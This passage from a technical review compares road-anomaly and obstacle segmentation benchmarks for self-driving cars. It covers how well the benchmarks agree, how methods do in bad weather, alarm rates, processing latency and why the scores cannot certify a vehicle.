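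Embedding density has an AP of 61.7 on Lost and Found NoKnown and 0.8 on RoadObstacle21. Both sets test for obstacles on the road, and obstacles cover 0.12% of pixels in each, but the roads in Lost and Found look much more like those in Cityscapes. The rank correlation between the two sets is 0.60 for all ten methods and 0.92 without embedding density. So the ranking on one set predicts the ranking on the other fairly well for nine of the methods, but the Lost and Found scores gave no sign that embedding density would do so badly on RoadObstacle21.

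A newer example is PEBAL, the outlier-trained method that does worse than plain softmax on RoadObstacle21. Xia and colleagues list these official test scores.

| Method | AP, Fishyscapes Lost & Found | AP, FS Static | AP, RoadAnomaly21 | AP, RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 44.2 | 92.4 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Maximised entropy | 30.0 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| Softmax | 2.9 | 15.4 | 28.0 | 15.7 |

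A developer who relied on Fishyscapes would choose PEBAL over maximised entropy, but PEBAL's AP is 80 points lower on RoadObstacle21. Cars will drive on roads that are in none of these benchmarks, so a method's worst score across several benchmarks is probably a better guide than its best.

### Bad weather and darkness

Xia and colleagues released ComsAmy in April 2025 because existing benchmarks contain mostly clear-weather images. Of its 468 web photographs, 250 show clear weather and 218 show rain, frost, fog, blizzards, sandstorms or night. The scenes include motorways, city streets, country roads, forests, grasslands, deserts and polar regions. Anomalies cover 13.02% of the pixels, almost the same share as in RoadAnomaly21, so AP values from these two benchmarks are roughly comparable, unlike those from most pairs of benchmarks.

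The next table compares the two parts of the set. The last row shows Mask2Anomaly after Xia and colleagues retrained it with their generated images and new training objective.

| Method | AP, clear | AP, bad conditions | FPR95, clear | FPR95, bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 32.9 | 19.3 | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| PEBAL | 40.4 | 21.3 | 55.4% | 84.2% |
| RPL | 65.4 | 49.7 | 43.6% | 61.4% |
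| Mask2Anomaly, retrained | 72.9 | 52.3 | 31.5% | 54.1% |

Every method does worse in bad conditions. PEBAL's advantage over softmax almost disappears in those conditions, and RPL wrongly flags 61% of the normal pixels when it finds 95% of the anomalous ones. Retraining improves Mask2Anomaly overall, but its AP still differs by 20 points between the two parts.

The drop may not be entirely due to the weather, because the two parts show different places and objects. A photograph of a sandstorm probably also shows a desert road, which even on a clear day would look unlike the German cities in a network's training images. Xia and colleagues found that RPL and Mask2Anomaly did fairly well in night, frost and fog, and worst in sandstorms, blizzards and rain. That order is uncertain, because the 218 images are spread over six conditions, or about 36 each.

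ComsAmy isn't easy even in clear weather. The original Mask2Anomaly has an AP of 88.7 and an FPR95 of 14.6% on RoadAnomaly21, but 60.7 and 60.2% on all of ComsAmy. Even the retrained version does worse on ComsAmy's clear images than the original does on RoadAnomaly21, so the wider range of places and objects seems to matter as well as the weather.

Results on the night and snowstorm images that Chan and colleagues left out of their main obstacle scores support the same conclusion. The table shows mean component F1, which doesn't depend directly on the share of obstacle pixels.

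| Method | Main 327 images | Night | Snowstorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy | 54.2 | 12.1 | 17.5 |
| SynBoost | 40.4 | 10.2 | 20.7 |
| Road inpainting | 40.2 | 28.0 | 35.0 |
| Softmax | 6.9 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Ensemble | 1.3 | 16.9 | 0.0 |

Maximised entropy loses more than two thirds of its score in both conditions and falls from first place to third. Road inpainting loses much less and comes first in both. The ensemble, second worst on the main images, comes second at night, though this may be due more to the small number of night images than to the ensemble itself.

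Road inpainting's lead in snow should also be treated with caution. The snowstorm images are probably the 55 snowfall frames that Lis and colleagues filmed while developing the method, since embedding density has an AP of 0.9 in both sets of results. That would leave 30 night images and explain why Bogdoll and colleagues count only 55 extra frames while Chan and colleagues count 85. The method is also given the outline of the road, which a car would have trouble finding in a snowstorm.

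### Test photographs and ordinary drives

Every image in RoadAnomaly21 contains at least one anomaly, and the scenes in the obstacle sets are staged around an obstacle. A method could exploit this by rescaling its scores within each image so that the strangest region always gets the highest score. This might raise its AP on the benchmark, but on an ordinary drive the method would flag something in every frame. A fair test would need many images of empty roads.

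The benchmarks also don't measure how often a car meets such objects, which determines how many of its alarms are real. Most of maximised entropy's detections on RoadObstacle21 are correct, with 252 obstacles found and 151 false regions at the loosest threshold. If only one image in 10,000 showed an obstacle and the number of false regions per image stayed the same, 10,000 images would contain about 4,600 false regions and at most one or two correct ones. Ordinary roads are probably easier than the test roads, so the real ratio should be better, but the benchmark doesn't include the data needed to calculate it. The crash figures that Pinggera and colleagues cite don't help, because they leave out objects that drivers avoided.

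Bogdoll and colleagues point out that nobody can record anomalies that would put people in danger. So the real-image sets contain crates placed on a quiet street, but no ladder sliding off the van ahead at motorway speed. The scenes in Street Obstacle Sequences and CARLA-WildLife contain no other vehicles or people.

Some of the anomalies would not affect the car. In RoadAnomaly21 they can be in the sky, and in StreetHazards most are in places that don't matter for driving. CODA is closer to ordinary traffic, because its makers searched existing driving datasets for unusual objects. For one part, people checked clusters of lidar points that an object detector couldn't classify. But most of the objects in CODA are beside the road, and they are labeled with boxes, so the dataset can't be used directly to score pixel masks.

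The benchmarks also differ in location and viewpoint. The single-image obstacle tests show German and Swiss roads, except for the Hyderabad set. RoadAnomaly21 has images from around the world, but they were taken from many different positions, and Bogdoll and colleagues warn that this variation makes it hard to transfer a method to a car's own cameras.

### From a mask to a manoeuvre

The scores don't measure how long a method takes. Chan and colleagues timed the methods separately on a workstation graphics card, where maximised entropy took 1.07 seconds per image and SynBoost took 2.09. At 50 km/h, a car travels 15 m while maximised entropy processes one image and 29 m while SynBoost does. At 130 km/h, the distances are 39 m and 75 m. Faster hardware would shorten these distances, but two methods with the same AP can still give a car very different amounts of warning.

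*Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022) studied how far ahead a driverless race car must detect an obstacle to steer round it safely. The distance was about 100 m and hardly grew above 200 km/h. At 300 km/h, a processing time of 200 milliseconds would add another 17 m, and the paper set a target of 130 to 150 m. These figures apply to race cars on a track, but they relate detection to speed, which the anomaly benchmarks don't do.

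No published study seems to link a method's score on these benchmarks to whether a car detects an obstacle in time to brake. Researchers could measure the distance at which a method first flags each obstacle reliably, using Street Obstacle Sequences for slow traffic and Lost and Found, which covers longer distances, for faster traffic.

Even timely detection wouldn't determine what the car does next. Researchers test planners, the software that chooses the car's path, in two ways. An open-loop test compares the planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner's choices move the car and so change what its sensors record next. According to *CriticalScenes* (2026), a planner that does well in open-loop tests won't necessarily do well in closed-loop tests of dangerous situations. One such closed-loop test, NeuroNCAP, rebuilds recorded streets in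 software and alters them to provoke unsafe behaviour.

Anomaly benchmarks are further from driving than open-loop tests because they involve no path. Their scores would be the same even if a planner braked hard for a false alarm or ignored a correct mask that flickered from frame to frame. Closed-loop tests do involve driving, but *Fail2Drive* (2026) describes existing ones as lacking a wide variety of unfamiliar objects and behaviour. It notes that tests in the CARLA simulator usually reuse the objects and scenarios from training.

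### Certification and its alternatives

Chan and colleagues write that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment" because its dataset is far too small to represent every possible anomaly. They add that the results apply only to the training set-up they specify. According to the datasheet published with the images, certification would need at least a larger dataset.

Suppose a method detected all 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 and each was an independent sample of the obstacles on real roads. At 95% confidence, its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.8%, or about one obstacle in 130. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent obstacles without a miss. The images would also have to come from the roads and weather in which the car will drive, so adding more photographs like those in RoadObstacle21 wouldn't be enough.

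It isn't clear whether any regulator uses these scores. The closest industrial example is a research contest organised by valeo.ai, a laboratory of the car-parts supplier Valeo. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) report nearly 100 submissions in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*. The contest tested how well networks label ordinary classes in disturbed images, such as those with lens flare, and how well they detect unknown objects. One subset of the test images comes from SegmentMeIfYouCan. According to *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024), the official score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which favours networks that are good at both. A network with 80 on one part and 20 on the other gets 32, while an ordinary average would give it 50. The contest shows that an industrial laboratory finds such scores useful for comparing research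 methods, but not that any company uses them to approve cars.

The benchmarks are most useful for comparing methods. Before these shared tests, developers could report results on images they chose themselves, which could hide a weakness such as embedding density's poor performance on unfamiliar roads.

A poor result is also stronger evidence than a good one. The main obstacle images are mostly daylight scenes, the scoring ignores everything off the road, and the default mask threshold is chosen using the correct answers. A method that misses a third of the obstacles under those conditions is unlikely to do better on an unlit road in the rain. The scores therefore give a rough lower bound on how difficult the task is, but only for single photographs. A car approaching a crate films it many times and may also have lidar or radar, so missing the crate in one image doesn't mean the car would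 hit it.
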